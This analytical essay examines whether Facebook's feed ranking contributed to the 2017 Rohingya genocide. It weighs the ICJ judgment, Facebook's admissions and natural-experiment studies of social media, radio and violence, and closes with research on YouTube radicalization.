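Some soldiers certainly used Facebook and repeated the language that circulated there. On August 26, 2017, an infantryman told his 5,000 followers about people "facing the danger of Muslim dogs." *Myanmar's Rohingya People Called 'Muslim Dogs' Before Attacks, ICJ Hears* (Johnson, 2026) describes a video posted that month, which lawyers for The Gambia cited in court. In it, a soldier promises to "clear the villages where those animals live" and tells listeners to bring swords if they can carry them.

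The video is stronger evidence for the causal claim than thousands of general insults, because it is a call for civilians to join an attack. Civilians did take part. The Lemkin Institute, a group that works on genocide prevention, describes soldiers and vigilantes from the Rakhine ethnic group burning villages together. But there is no evidence that any vigilante joined because he saw this clip or one like it.

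Soldiers could have learned to call Muslims animals from Facebook, but also from monks, their families or the army, which had its own courses on the supposed Muslim threat. Their hateful posts therefore do little to confirm that online propaganda shaped their conduct. The claim does pass a hoop test, since it would be harder to believe if the soldiers had shown no sign of the propaganda's influence.

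The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, also posted on his Facebook page on September 1, a week into the operation, that Myanmar "has no Rohingya race." The post shows how he thought about the people his troops were driving out, but he probably didn't need Facebook to form that opinion.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

The International Court of Justice drew that distinction, between a post as a sign of what someone wants and a post as a cause of what others do, throughout its judgment of November 19, 2026. The Gambia had sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, and the judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. Myanmar's government rejected the ruling through a spokeswoman for Min Aung Hlaing, who is now president. According to AsiaOne's *Myanmar dismisses UN court ruling finding country responsible of Rohingya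 genocide* (2026), the government called the ruling "unfair" and pointed to the divided vote.

Genocide requires intent to destroy a group, at least in part. Governments rarely put such intent in writing, so judges infer it from conduct. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) treats anti-Rohingya hate speech as part of the general context of the operations, along with discriminatory laws, earlier military operations and the forced displacement of the population. The judges then considered how the army had selected its targets, its sexual violence, its treatment of children and the scale of its actions. They asked whether genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference, which is a demanding form of process tracing.

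Solomon (2026), in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?*, an opinion article critical of Meta, describes how the judges assessed the Facebook evidence. They examined a "Facebook Military Network" of 43 pages and noted more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech on 36 of them in the second half of 2017. The commander-in-chief's office page had about 2.9 million followers. The judges treated the campaign as circumstantial evidence of intent. They also found that the campaign and a history of discriminatory legislation had together "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence."

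That last phrase is the nearest any court has come to a causal finding about Facebook in Myanmar. But the judges attributed the atmosphere to propaganda and legislation together, and an atmosphere can be conducive to violence that would have happened anyway. The finding is also about the military's campaign, so the relevant comparison is with a Myanmar in which the army did not run those pages. It supports no particular conclusion about how Facebook ordered its feed.

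Using the posts to prove intent does even less to establish Facebook's influence. A general's post denying that a people exists is evidence of his intentions even if nobody reads it. Proof of intent may make it harder to argue that the campaign would not have happened without Facebook, since generals already set on destroying the Rohingya had less need of an angry public.

The Gambia also argued that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide, which the Convention prohibits separately. The judges rejected this by fourteen votes to one. According to Solomon, they accepted that the posts encouraged hatred and violence, but were not satisfied that the people who posted them had the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya or had directly appealed for genocide. Incitement to genocide is a breach whether or not anyone acts on it, so a ruling for either side would have left open whether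 the posts led to killings.

Meta was not a party, because the court hears only disputes between states. The judgment has a heading for the military's Facebook network, covering eight of its 646 paragraphs, but none for the company's software. *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a case summary by the UN investigators at the IIMM, reports that they gave the parties nine analytical reports, including one on hate speech on Facebook, and that the judges put considerable weight on six of the nine. The judgment strengthens the evidence that the military ran a campaign of hatred on Facebook, but it adds little to what the Fact-Finding Mission had reported about Facebook's own contribution.

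### What Facebook admitted

In 2018 Facebook commissioned BSR, which advises companies on human rights and other social issues, to assess its impact in Myanmar. BSR's staff spoke to about 60 people, most of them in the country. They concluded that Facebook had become a means for people who wanted to spread hate and cause harm, and that posts had been linked to violence offline. They mostly recommended that Facebook enforce its content rules, hire people who knew the country and work with local organizations.

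Facebook published the assessment that November and accepted its central criticism, that "we weren't doing enough to help prevent our platform from being used" to incite violence. This is good evidence of that failure, because a company has little reason to admit to one that did not happen. But Facebook was admitting that it failed to stop other people, which is relevant to the comparison with a better-moderated Facebook but does not show that the feed made a difference.

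The strongest evidence against the company concerns moderation. In mid-2014, the summer of the Mandalay riot, Facebook staff admitted that they had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin. The company has never disclosed how many it had in 2017. It claimed to have hired dozens more by mid-2018.

For example, one post accused a human rights defender of cooperating with the Fact-Finding Mission, called him a national traitor and emphasized that he was Muslim. Users shared it more than 1,000 times, and some comments called for him to be killed. The UN's investigators reported the post to Facebook repeatedly and got a slow and ineffective response, so a villager in Rakhine who reported a post had no reason to expect a better one.

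Amnesty later asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from amplifying hatred. Meta replied that it had invested significantly in Myanmar since then and could not discuss the earlier period because of litigation. This reply is barely evidence either way, because lawyers would have recommended it whether or not the company had something to hide.

### Whether ranking did the work

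In its 2022 report, Amnesty went further than the other inquiries by blaming the ranking system in particular. Nobody outside Facebook had measured amplification in Myanmar, so Amnesty relied heavily on the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021.

The documents it features most prominently are damaging, but none is about Myanmar in 2017. One, from 2016, contains the line "Our recommendation systems grow the problem," referring to extremism. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that this research looked at political groups in Germany. Three others date from 2019. In one, a departing or former employee wrote that there was compelling evidence that virality, recommendations and optimizing for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on Facebook. According to another, the company acted against only about 2 percent of the hate speech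 on the platform.

These are good evidence of general causation. People with access to the data thought that Facebook's design could help hatred spread, and they had no obvious motive to make this up. Applying their conclusion to the Rohingya takes an extra step, because Facebook began giving heavy weight to reshares in 2018, after most of the Rohingya had fled. An employee describing the platform in 2019 was therefore describing a different formula from the one used in 2017. The 2017 feed also ranked posts by predicted engagement, though, and may have treated incitement in much the same way.

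Amnesty also claims that the algorithms delivered incitement "directly to the people most likely to act upon such incitement." The mechanism doesn't support a claim that strong, because the software predicted who would click, comment or share, not who would commit violence. Some people who share a call to violence might join in, but many more will share it without taking part, and some attackers may not share anything.

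One finding in Amnesty's report is much more direct evidence, because it can separate the effect of ranking from that of popularity. Facebook staff found that 70 percent of the views of a video of Wirathu had come through chaining, the feature that automatically lines up another video after the one a user has chosen to watch. Wirathu's fame could explain why people searched for the video or why friends passed it on, but it explains much less well why the video came up after something else.

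The date of those views has not been established, so it is unclear whether the finding bears on the 2017 violence. Facebook removed Wirathu's page in early 2018. If the views came after the attacks, they can't have contributed to them. They would show how chaining could spread a video by an anti-Muslim preacher, and might show that the company had still not fixed the problem. Without a date, the figure should not appear in a list of causes of the 2017 violence.

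Even a figure from the summer of 2017 would need careful interpretation. It concerns one video, which staff may have examined because its numbers were unusual. The percentage doesn't show the size of the audience, since 70 percent could mean 1,400 views or 1.4 million. An automatically played video can count as viewed after a few seconds. Chaining is a recommendation feature for video, so the result would not apply to the main feed, where people saw most posts.

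Three other explanations have to be set against ranking, and the published record does not rule out any of them.

| Rival explanation | Evidence for it | What could separate ranking from it |
|---|---|---|
| The military's pages had huge followings | About 2.9 million people followed the page of the commander-in-chief's office | Logs showing whether each view came from a followed page, a friend's share or a recommendation |
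| The army would have attacked anyway | It had moved troops into the area beforehand and had expelled Rohingya in earlier decades | Orders, minutes or testimony showing whether the generals took public opinion into account |
| Too few moderators removed the posts | Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator in mid-2014 | The reach of the same posts in a newest-first feed with the same moderators |

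The most direct alternative to ranking as an explanation for the propaganda's reach is the number of people who followed the military's pages. When Facebook took down a large group of military-linked pages and accounts in August 2018, it said almost 12 million people followed the pages, in a country with around 20 million users. Some of those people will have followed several pages, but an organization with that audience could fill a newest-first feed with propaganda by posting often, which the military did. Ranking might have increased the propaganda's reach a great deal or very little, and it might even have reduced the reach of the duller army announcements.

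The followings still depended partly on the software, because Facebook recommended pages to its users. People who found a celebrity page through a recommendation could then have received army propaganda from it for years. If so, part of the apparent effect of followers is an earlier effect of ranking. Facebook's records of how each person came to follow a page would show how large that part was. The Gambia tried to obtain Facebook data for its case, but no inquiry has published such an analysis.

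### How strong is the case?

Ranking could have made a material contribution without influencing the generals, by increasing hatred among civilians and so making some attacks more likely or more brutal. This claim is easier to defend than one about the generals, and there is a reasonable argument for it even without Facebook's logs. Facebook had no real rival in Myanmar on which the same rumors would have spread equally well. The people who ran the military's pages, as many as 700 according to a 2018 *New York Times* investigation, did so for years and could see each day what increased their audience. People running accounts of this kind kept seeking engagement, which suggests that it worked.

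The harm may also have begun before August 2017. Ma Ba Tha campaigned on Facebook for four laws on race and religion, including one on population control, and parliament passed all of them in 2015. The campaign made hostility toward Muslims look respectable shortly before a general election, when politicians were afraid to oppose it. Ma Ba Tha also used sermons and petitions, so the laws might have passed without Facebook, but Facebook could still have been a contributing cause.

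A sceptic can argue that the army was expelling Rohingya long before Facebook existed. It drove about 200,000 into Bangladesh in 1978 and some 250,000 more in 1991 and 1992. In 2012, when only a few percent of people in Myanmar were online, mobs in Rakhine State burned Muslim neighborhoods and displaced well over 100,000 people. The state had denied most Rohingya citizenship for decades. In August 2017 it had troops in place, a militant attack to respond to and a commander who described the Rohingya as an "unfinished job." It's difficult to identify anything in this history that depended on how Facebook ordered posts in its feed.

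The earlier expulsions show that the army could expel people without help from Facebook, so anyone who claims that it needed help in 2017 should be able to say what had changed. The comparison is imperfect because the 2017 expulsion was much larger, and because the military had by then given up some of its power to elected politicians, so it may have cared more about public opinion. The published evidence includes no order, minute or testimony in which a senior officer treated public support on Facebook as a condition for going ahead.

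The local evidence is also thin. Rakhine is one of the poorest parts of the country, and none of the inquiries established how many of the villagers who joined the soldiers used Facebook, what they saw there, or whether they went willingly. Interviewing a few dozen of these villagers and matching their answers to their account records would have provided better evidence about the effects of Facebook's ranking than collecting another 10,000 hateful posts.

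On this evidence, Facebook as a platform very probably contributed to hatred of the Rohingya, and a post on it very probably set off the riot in Mandalay. Ranking probably added to the hatred, though nobody knows by how much. The army's campaign would probably have gone ahead even if the feed had shown the newest posts first. The evidence doesn't establish whether fewer civilians would have joined in, or fewer people would have died, if Facebook had ordered its posts differently, though that question matters most for the case against the algorithm.

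## Outages, coverage maps and other natural experiments on violence

Investigators in Myanmar had only one army's campaign to study and could not compare it with a Myanmar without Facebook. Economists and political scientists have looked for the missing comparison in accidents, such as a server failure or a hill that blocked a radio signal. Researchers call these studies natural experiments because an accident takes the place of random assignment. They are the only quantitative studies of the question that count attacks rather than views, clicks or survey answers.

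### Two methods and their assumptions

Comparing towns that have many Facebook users with towns that have few is misleading because of confounding. Difference-in-differences is a method that compares changes instead of levels. Suppose attacks on a minority become more common in tense weeks, when public hostility toward it is high. The table shows invented numbers of attacks per 1,000 towns.

| Towns | Quiet week | Tense week | Rise |
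|---|---|---|---|
| Many users, Facebook working | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Few users, Facebook working | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Many users, Facebook down | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Few users, Facebook down | 3 | 5 | 2 |

While Facebook is working, a tense week adds 6 attacks in the towns with many users and 2 in the others. The difference, 4 attacks, is the estimated effect of Facebook. Permanent differences between the towns cancel out, and so does anything that raises violence equally everywhere. The method assumes that without Facebook, attacks would have risen by the same number in both groups (economists call this parallel trends). This assumption would be wrong if the towns with many users also had more organized neo-Nazis, who would react to a tense week whether or not they were online.

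An outage helps to test this. It does not change how many neo-Nazis live in a town, so if they caused the 4 extra attacks, those attacks should continue during the outage, but in the table they stop. Subtracting the outage result from the ordinary one (4 − 0) gives what economists call a triple difference. This method assumes that an outage affects violence only by cutting people off from Facebook.

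The other method uses an instrumental variable, which is some accident that gave certain places more users than others:

effect per user = difference in violence due to the accident / difference in users due to the accident

If an accident left some cities with 1,000 more users and 2 more hate crimes than similar cities, the estimate is one extra crime for every 500 users. The accident must have noticeably changed the number of users, which researchers can check. It must also have no other connection with violence, which they can support with evidence but cannot prove.

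### Attacks on refugees in Germany

About a million refugees came to Germany in 2015 and 2016. Two organizations that support refugees and oppose racism recorded 3,335 incidents against them between January 2015 and early 2017, including 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) used these records to test whether Facebook helped turn hostility into violence.

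The researchers measured how tense each week was by counting posts that contained the German word for refugee on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other German party. There were 84 such posts a week on average. To measure local exposure, they found the home towns of about 39,600 people who had been active on the page and calculated the number of these users per resident. They then followed 4,466 municipalities for 111 weeks. One town can hardly change the national number of posts, so local attacks prompting more posts cannot explain the pattern.

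Müller and Schwarz found that attacks rose more in tense weeks in municipalities where more people used the AfD page. They measured tension by the number of posts, and compared a week one standard deviation above the average with a week one standard deviation below it. When two municipalities differed by one standard deviation in users of the page, the rise in attacks was larger in the one with more users, by 35 percent of the average attack rate.

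The AfD's share of the local vote did not predict the same pattern, which is evidence against the objection that the page's users just mark the places with more far-right sympathizers. Müller and Schwarz also got similar results when they measured Facebook use with the German page for Nutella, which people of all politics eat. Posts on the AfD page about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees.

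They then studied 313 cases in which a municipality had severe internet problems in a particular week, and eight large failures of Facebook itself. Attacks were about 70 percent below average during the local outages and about 40 percent below average in weeks when Facebook failed. Places with many users of the AfD page otherwise had extra attacks in tense weeks, but this increase disappeared during both kinds of outage.

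The local outages are weaker evidence than the percentages make them seem. Municipalities in the full data set had an attack about once every 150 weeks, so 313 municipality-weeks would normally contain only about two. A 70 percent reduction therefore means one or two fewer attacks. The triple difference was also more than five times as large as the Facebook effect that the outages were supposed to cancel. Losing access to Facebook could reduce that effect to zero, but it's hard to see how it could do much more.

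Facebook's own failures affected the whole country, which had about 30 incidents a week, but there were only eight such failures. With the basic controls, the margin of error runs from no cancellation to well over complete cancellation. Large Facebook outages also tend to last hours, but the analysis treats the whole week as affected. Losing Facebook for a few hours could hardly prevent 40 percent of a week's attacks, so some of that drop is probably chance.

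Müller and Schwarz changed how they described this result. In what appears to be the earliest abstract of *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, the effect "decreases with internet outages." In the abstracts of Müller and Schwarz (2018) and the 2019 version, outages "fully undo the correlation" between social media and hate crime. That phrase was gone by their June 2020 revision and is absent from the abstract of the journal article, Müller and Schwarz (2021), where they say about outages only that they used their timing to establish causality. Removing the phrase was not a retraction, but people who cite the study for the claim that outages eliminated the effect are citing a working paper.

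The German results also do not show whether Facebook increased the total number of attacks. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, point out that hostile posts might only have moved attacks to days with more such content. An arsonist who would have acted in March might act in February instead. A study that compares one week with another would count that as an effect of Facebook, although the year's total would stay the same.

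The German evidence makes it more likely than not that Facebook contributed to some attacks on refugees, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Müller and Schwarz argue that social media spreads hatred that has other sources, not that it creates such crimes "out of thin air".

### Twitter in the United States, VK in Russia

Müller and Schwarz also studied Twitter, using its early adoption at a festival as their instrument. Twitter caught on at South by Southwest in Texas in March 2007, and early adopters there helped it spread at home. Some American counties therefore had more Twitter users years later, partly because of who happened to attend the festival. Müller and Schwarz assume that, without those extra users, hate crime in these counties would have followed the same course as elsewhere.

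As Bursztyn and colleagues summarize the results, anti-Muslim hate crimes increased in counties with many Twitter users, but only after Donald Trump began campaigning for president. The effect of Trump's tweets came from places that already had nationalist groups. If Twitter's presence had been enough to increase hate crime, the gap between counties should have appeared earlier. The timing suggests that the cause was either what people read on Twitter or the campaign's effect on people who happened to use it. It is not evidence that ranking in particular was responsible, since Trump's campaign began in 2015 and Twitter did hardly any ranking before 2016.

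Bursztyn and colleagues studied a longer period in Russia, where the dominant social network is VKontakte, or VK. Pavel Durov launched it in 2006 while studying at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. Durov's fellow students signed up, then their friends and relatives at home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in those years therefore got VK sooner and still had more users in 2011. Such cities might also have been more outward-looking, so the researchers controlled for the number of students each city had sent several years earlier and several years later.

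They compared VK use with hate crimes recorded between 2007 and 2015 in 625 cities. On average they found no consistent effect, though the margins of error were wide enough to allow a large one. But the effect varied with the 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly nationalist party that had stood for parliament before VK existed. In cities where Rodina had done best, 10 percent more VK users meant 21.7 percent more hate crimes, while the effect was close to zero where the party had done worst.

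The effect was especially clear for crimes with more than one perpetrator, which suggests that VK helped people who already hated minorities to find each other. The instrument did not predict more hate crime in 2004–2006, before VK could have had any influence, so a hidden difference between the cities is a less likely explanation. But 21.7 percent is the estimate for the most nationalist city in the sample, so quoting it as the effect of social media in Russia would be a mistake.

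Bursztyn and colleagues also tested whether VK changed beliefs. Because people may hide their prejudices from an interviewer, the researchers ran a list experiment in 2018 with 4,447 people in 124 cities. Participants reported only how many statements they agreed with, not which ones. One group saw four harmless statements, and the other saw the same four plus "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." If, for example, the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40 percent of people would agree with the added one. The actual estimate was about 38 percent, compared with 33 percent when the researchers asked directly.

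They estimate that a 10 percent increase in VK users raised the share of people with such feelings by 9.5 percentage points but did not make people more willing to admit to them. The first number is suspiciously large. In a city where 30 percent of people used VK, a 10 percent increase would mean 3 new users for every 100 residents, yet 9 or 10 residents in every 100 would have become hostile. New users might have made up the difference by influencing existing users or people who never went online, but the survey covered few cities and the estimate is imprecise. The estimate is better evidence that VK increased hidden hostility than of the size of the increase.

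In both countries the effect appeared where nationalism was already strong, so a null result from a peaceful country would be weak evidence about Myanmar. A positive result from Russia concerns street violence by small groups rather than a state-directed campaign.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

The best-known natural experiment on media and genocide involves radio rather than the internet. In 1994, extremists in Rwanda's government organized the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station with close ties to the extremists, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that killers would go unpunished. An international tribunal later convicted its founders.

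*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses the accidental differences in radio reception created by Rwanda's hills. A ridge can block a signal, so one village may hear a station that a similar village nearby cannot. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how much of each village had reception and compared this with the number of people prosecuted there for taking part in the genocide. The courts had prosecuted about 77,000 people for organized violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for violence outside those groups.

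Villages with one standard deviation more RTLM reception had 12 to 13 percent more participants in the genocide. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants across Rwanda to the station, or a tenth of the total. Reception of another station that did not call for genocide made no difference, so the cause was probably RTLM's content rather than radio itself.

The broadcasts also affected villages that could not hear them. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the broadcasts added 6,000 militia members through reception in their own villages and another 16,000 through reception in neighboring ones. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the station persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited people face to face. This interference would mislead anyone who compared a village that had reception with the one next door, because the second village would seem unaffected even though the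 militia had recruited there because of the radio.

Gordon Danning, then a researcher at a free-speech organization, disputes the estimate in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). He argues that reception in a village is a poor measure of who listened. Research in Zambia and Kenya found that people carried radios to the fields and listened in groups. Rwandans farmed many of the hillsides, where signals are better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on a shop roof with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. About 34 percent of households owned a radio, but Yanagizawa-Drott's map showed reception for only about 20 percent of the population, so some people probably listened where the map showed no signal.

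If such errors are random, they blur the difference between villages and make the estimated effect too small. The objection would then be a reason to think the radio did more harm than Yanagizawa-Drott found. Danning's argument against the estimate is stronger if the errors follow a pattern, for example if the shape of the land influenced both the signal and where people built their houses.

Danning also tested whether knowing a village's radio reception helps to predict how many of its people took part. Given two villages picked at random, Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly identified the one with more participants 64.4 percent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 percent without it. The station therefore explains little of the variation between villages. But a factor that caused a tenth of the violence need not improve such predictions much, because differences in the other nine tenths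 can easily hide its effect.

Other research gives reasons for caution. Hollie Nyseth Brehm analyzed the same data by commune, a larger unit than the village, and found no significant association with the level of killing. Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilized most of them. He also noted that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Danning himself writes, in a summary for his employer, FIRE, that his result does not prove that the broadcasts had no effect, and that some of them clearly helped people who were already killing.

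Even if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, the probability of causation for a randomly chosen perpetrator is only about 10 percent, but 51,000 additional participants would still be an enormous harm. The case also shows how much a medium might contribute to a genocide without software that learns what its audience likes.

### Phone coverage and conflict in Myanmar

Researchers in Myanmar have used phone signals much as Yanagizawa-Drott used radio signals. Before 2013, a SIM card could cost $2,000. By August 2014 the price had fallen to $1.50, and most people who went online did so by phone, largely through Facebook. With data on signal coverage, researchers could compare conflict in places with and without a signal, before and after SIM cards became affordable.

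In *Information and Communication Technology and Ethnic Conflict in Myanmar* (2017), Bergren and Bailard compared phone coverage with violence in the territories of the country's ethnic groups. They expected cheap phones to help these groups organize armed rebellion, but found only marginal support for that idea. More often, better coverage was associated with less violence. However, they were counting violence by ethnic groups against the state. Even if coverage did calm rebels, we can learn almost nothing from it about the army's attacks on the Rohingya.

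Tuuli Tähtinen studied Facebook's effect on conflict in two versions of a paper, which reached different results. *When Facebook is the internet* (Tähtinen, 2021) combined local phone coverage with a sudden change in Facebook's availability and found that access reduced conflict on average, with signs that it might have made conflict worse where ethnic tension was especially high. The later version, *When Facebook Is the Internet* (Tähtinen, 2024), found no association between access to Facebook and either the probability or the intensity of conflict, with one exception.

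The exception is the region of the Rohingya crisis, where places with Facebook had a slightly higher probability of conflict. Facebook's critics would expect this, but Tähtinen describes the evidence as suggestive, and a slight difference in probability is far from showing that Facebook drove the violence. The finding also concerns whether conflict occurred, not how many people died in it. Tähtinen set out to identify a causal effect in the 2021 version but wrote of an association in the 2024 version, which is another reason not to rely heavily on either.

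Six weeks after Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021, it ordered phone companies to block all mobile data. *Technology of liberation or control?*, Alexander Fertig's post for a World Bank blog, compares townships that had many people within reach of a good signal with townships that had few. After the block, the number of Facebook posts in the country fell by more than half and the number of protests by about a quarter. For every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, protests fell by a further 8 to 9 percent. Fertig found no corresponding effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians.

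The protest result shows that this design can detect an effect on what people do, which makes the null result for violence more informative. But the null result applies only to a few weeks in 2021, when soldiers were shooting at protesters and Facebook was full of opposition to the army. In 2017, Facebook carried a different kind of content, aimed at a different group of people. A blackout may also make violence harder to report, and if it did so mainly in well-connected townships, it could create a false drop in recorded violence or hide a real increase.

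*Technology of Liberation or Control?*, a summary of the same research by Innovations for Poverty Action, which supported the project early on, reports that internet access was associated with more political violence and more military control in the long run. This does not contradict the null result, since a blackout of a few weeks would not undo organizations or hatreds built up over years. But the long-run comparison is more open to confounding, because places with good phone coverage tend to have roads, towns and army bases, which both the army and its opponents had reasons to fight over.

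### What a coverage map leaves out

All of these studies use the presence of a signal as a proxy for access. Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, reports that phone subscriptions in Myanmar rose within a few years from 10 percent of the population to more than 100 percent, which was possible because many people had several SIM cards. Yet only "well over half" of adults were online through mobile data. A coverage map gives the same value to a student who spends hours on Facebook and a grandmother next door who has never used it.

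Suppose that 1,000 towns would have 20 more attacks if everyone in them used Facebook than if nobody did, and that the effect is proportional to the number of users. Suppose also that 45 percent of people use it in towns with coverage, and 15 percent do in towns without, because they travel or work elsewhere. The two groups then differ by 30 percent of 20, or 6 attacks per 1,000 towns. A researcher who assumes that everyone in the covered towns uses Facebook and nobody in the others does will estimate the effect of full use at 6 attacks instead of 20. In a small sample, an effect of 6 may be impossible to distinguish from chance.

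Rumors also spread to people without phones or coverage, as they probably did in Mandalay in 2014, so places without coverage may not be an unexposed comparison group.

The problem is harder when an army runs the campaign. Suppose that hatred on Facebook persuaded the generals that the public would support them, and that they would not otherwise have attacked. They would choose which villages to burn based on where the Rohingya lived, whether or not those villages had a signal. Violence would rise equally in villages with and without a signal, so difference-in-differences would subtract the rise and give an estimate of zero, even though Facebook had been a but-for cause of the entire campaign.

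The opposite error is possible too. If soldiers advanced along roads, and phone companies had put their masts along the same roads, violence would be more common in areas with coverage even if Facebook had no influence on anyone.

These studies are therefore most informative about civilians. Tähtinen's later study found no sign outside the Rohingya crisis that Facebook made people in connected places more violent. This is evidence against a large local effect across Myanmar, which the study would probably have detected.

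### Access, content and the feed

The accidents in these studies changed who could use a medium or what it carried, but none changed how a feed ordered posts.

| Study | What differed | Comparison it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Schwarz, Germany | Local use of Facebook, number of hostile posts, outages | Facebook with and without access |
| Bursztyn and colleagues, Russia | How early and widely a city adopted VK | More VK users with fewer |
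| Yanagizawa-Drott, Rwanda | Reception of one radio station | A village that hears the propaganda with one that does not |
| Tähtinen, Myanmar | Phone coverage | Facebook available with unavailable |
| Fertig, Myanmar | A block on mobile data | Mobile internet with none |

An outage takes down groups, private messages, event pages and the reshare button along with the ranking system, so the loss of any of these could be responsible if attacks fall. One result in the German study bears more directly on ranking. The link between hostile posts and attacks was stronger in places where users of the AfD page received more likes and comments. This is equally consistent with a system that shows popular posts to more people and with a newest-first feed in a town where the page has many active supporters, because friends can encourage each other without an algorithm.

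Finding that access to a platform has no effect on violence would not rule out harm from ranking either. Suppose a platform with a newest-first feed would prevent 5 attacks a year by carrying warnings, but ranking the feed by engagement causes 5 more. The number of attacks is then the same with the platform as without it, so a study of outages or phone coverage would find no effect, even though the newest-first feed would have prevented 5 attacks.

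In 2017 Germany passed a law that threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to delete clearly illegal content. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, Rafael Jiménez Durán and co-authors found that the law made posts less toxic and reduced hate crime. This is some evidence of what a better-moderated Facebook might have achieved, but it is uncertain whether moderation would have had the same effect in Myanmar, where it would have had to restrain an army.

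Researchers could study the effect of ranking on violence in the same way only if a company had changed its ranking formula in some places before others, for reasons unrelated to violence there. If Facebook had cut the weight on reshares in half of a country's districts six months before the rest, researchers could have compared the change in attacks between the two halves. They would need the dates and locations of the change, and enough attacks to distinguish a real difference from chance. Even then, people in one district would see posts by people in another, so the change would have some effect in districts that did not yet have it.

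## What YouTube viewing records show about radicalization

YouTube's recommendation system is accused of leading ordinary viewers step by step to extremist videos. Outages reveal little about this because they take away the whole platform, not just the recommendations. Researchers have instead tested the accusation with records of what individual people watched or wrote. These records can show that someone went from one kind of channel to another, and sometimes which page they came from. It is much harder to tell from them whether the person would have gone there anyway.

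### Where the claim came from

In 2016 Zeynep Tufekci watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies to check some quotations, and YouTube began to recommend white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018) describes how Tufekci then used a second account to watch videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube soon recommended conspiracy theories about September 11. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. Tufekci concluded that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century."

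A couple of accounts can't show how often other people received such recommendations. The jogging example also shows that "extreme" recommendations can be harmless. A recommender that looks for videos enthusiasts enjoy would send joggers to videos about ultramarathons.

The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) profiled Caleb Cain, whose beliefs really had changed. Cain was a liberal college dropout, broke and depressed, when YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk show host who opposed feminism and later promoted white nationalists. By 2016 Cain was watching nearly 4,000 videos a year, many of them from far-right channels. He never accepted Holocaust denial, but he came to believe that innate differences in IQ explained racial inequality. In 2018 left-wing videos began to appear in his recommendations, and he eventually abandoned the far right.

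Cain gave the newspaper a log of more than 12,000 videos, which makes his account better evidence than most stories of conversion. But the log goes back only to 2015, and he found Molyneux in late 2014, so the only evidence for the recommendation that led him there is his memory. He was also looking for guidance at the time and might have found Molyneux another way. The reporter chose him because he had been drawn in, and nobody knows how many people saw the same video and forgot about it. YouTube told the newspaper that in its own tests, people who watched an extreme video received more moderate recommendations on average, but it declined to share the data, so its denial is weak evidence.

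### Commenters who moved toward the Alt-right

Because viewing histories are private, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) used public comments in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, collecting 72 million from 349 channels. Sixty-eight were ordinary media channels, and the researchers sorted the other 281 into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. The Alt-lite denied being white supremacist but entertained similar ideas, and the Alt-right included supporters of a white ethnostate. The researchers counted people as radicalized if they at first commented only on channels in the two milder groups and later commented on Alt-right ones.

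In 2017 about 1.25 million people commented on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos and on nothing more extreme. By 2018 more than 60,000 of them had commented on an Alt-right video, about 12 percent of those researchers could still track, or 5 percent of the original group. People who had started on media channels were much less likely to do so. Roughly 40 percent of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos but not on Alt-right ones.

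This is strong evidence that many people moved in the direction critics described, during the years they described. In a check of 900 comments, only 5 criticized the video. But a friendly comment on a white nationalist's video falls well short of supporting violence, and most viewers never comment.

The 40 percent figure is less striking than it looks. Most Alt-right channels published little before 2016, so anyone who liked them in 2018 had probably watched something else before, and similar channels are the obvious candidates. People who began on Alt-right channels also went on to comment on milder and mainstream ones. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call their results strong evidence of a radicalization pipeline, but concede that the results provide little insight into why it exists.

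### One record, two explanations

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people watch milder channels one year, and 100 of them watch an extremist channel the next. Sixty of those 100 found it by clicking a recommendation.

| | If the system led them there | If they were already looking |
|---|---|---|
| Watched milder channels in the first year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Watched an extremist channel in the second | 100 | 100 |
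| Arrived by clicking a recommendation | 60 | 60 |
| Would have watched one without recommendations | 40 | 95 |
| Watched one because of recommendations | 60 | 5 |

A complete viewing record contains only the first three rows, which are identical in the two columns. The last two rows depend on what people would have watched without the recommendations. If the 60 people who clicked had no interest in extremist channels until YouTube recommended one, recommendations caused all 60 to watch. If they already wanted such videos, most would have found one through a search or a friend's link, and the recommendation only made it easier to find.

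The effect could also be larger than the number of clicks, because some of the 40 people who arrived by other routes may have searched for a creator they had first come across in a recommendation months earlier.

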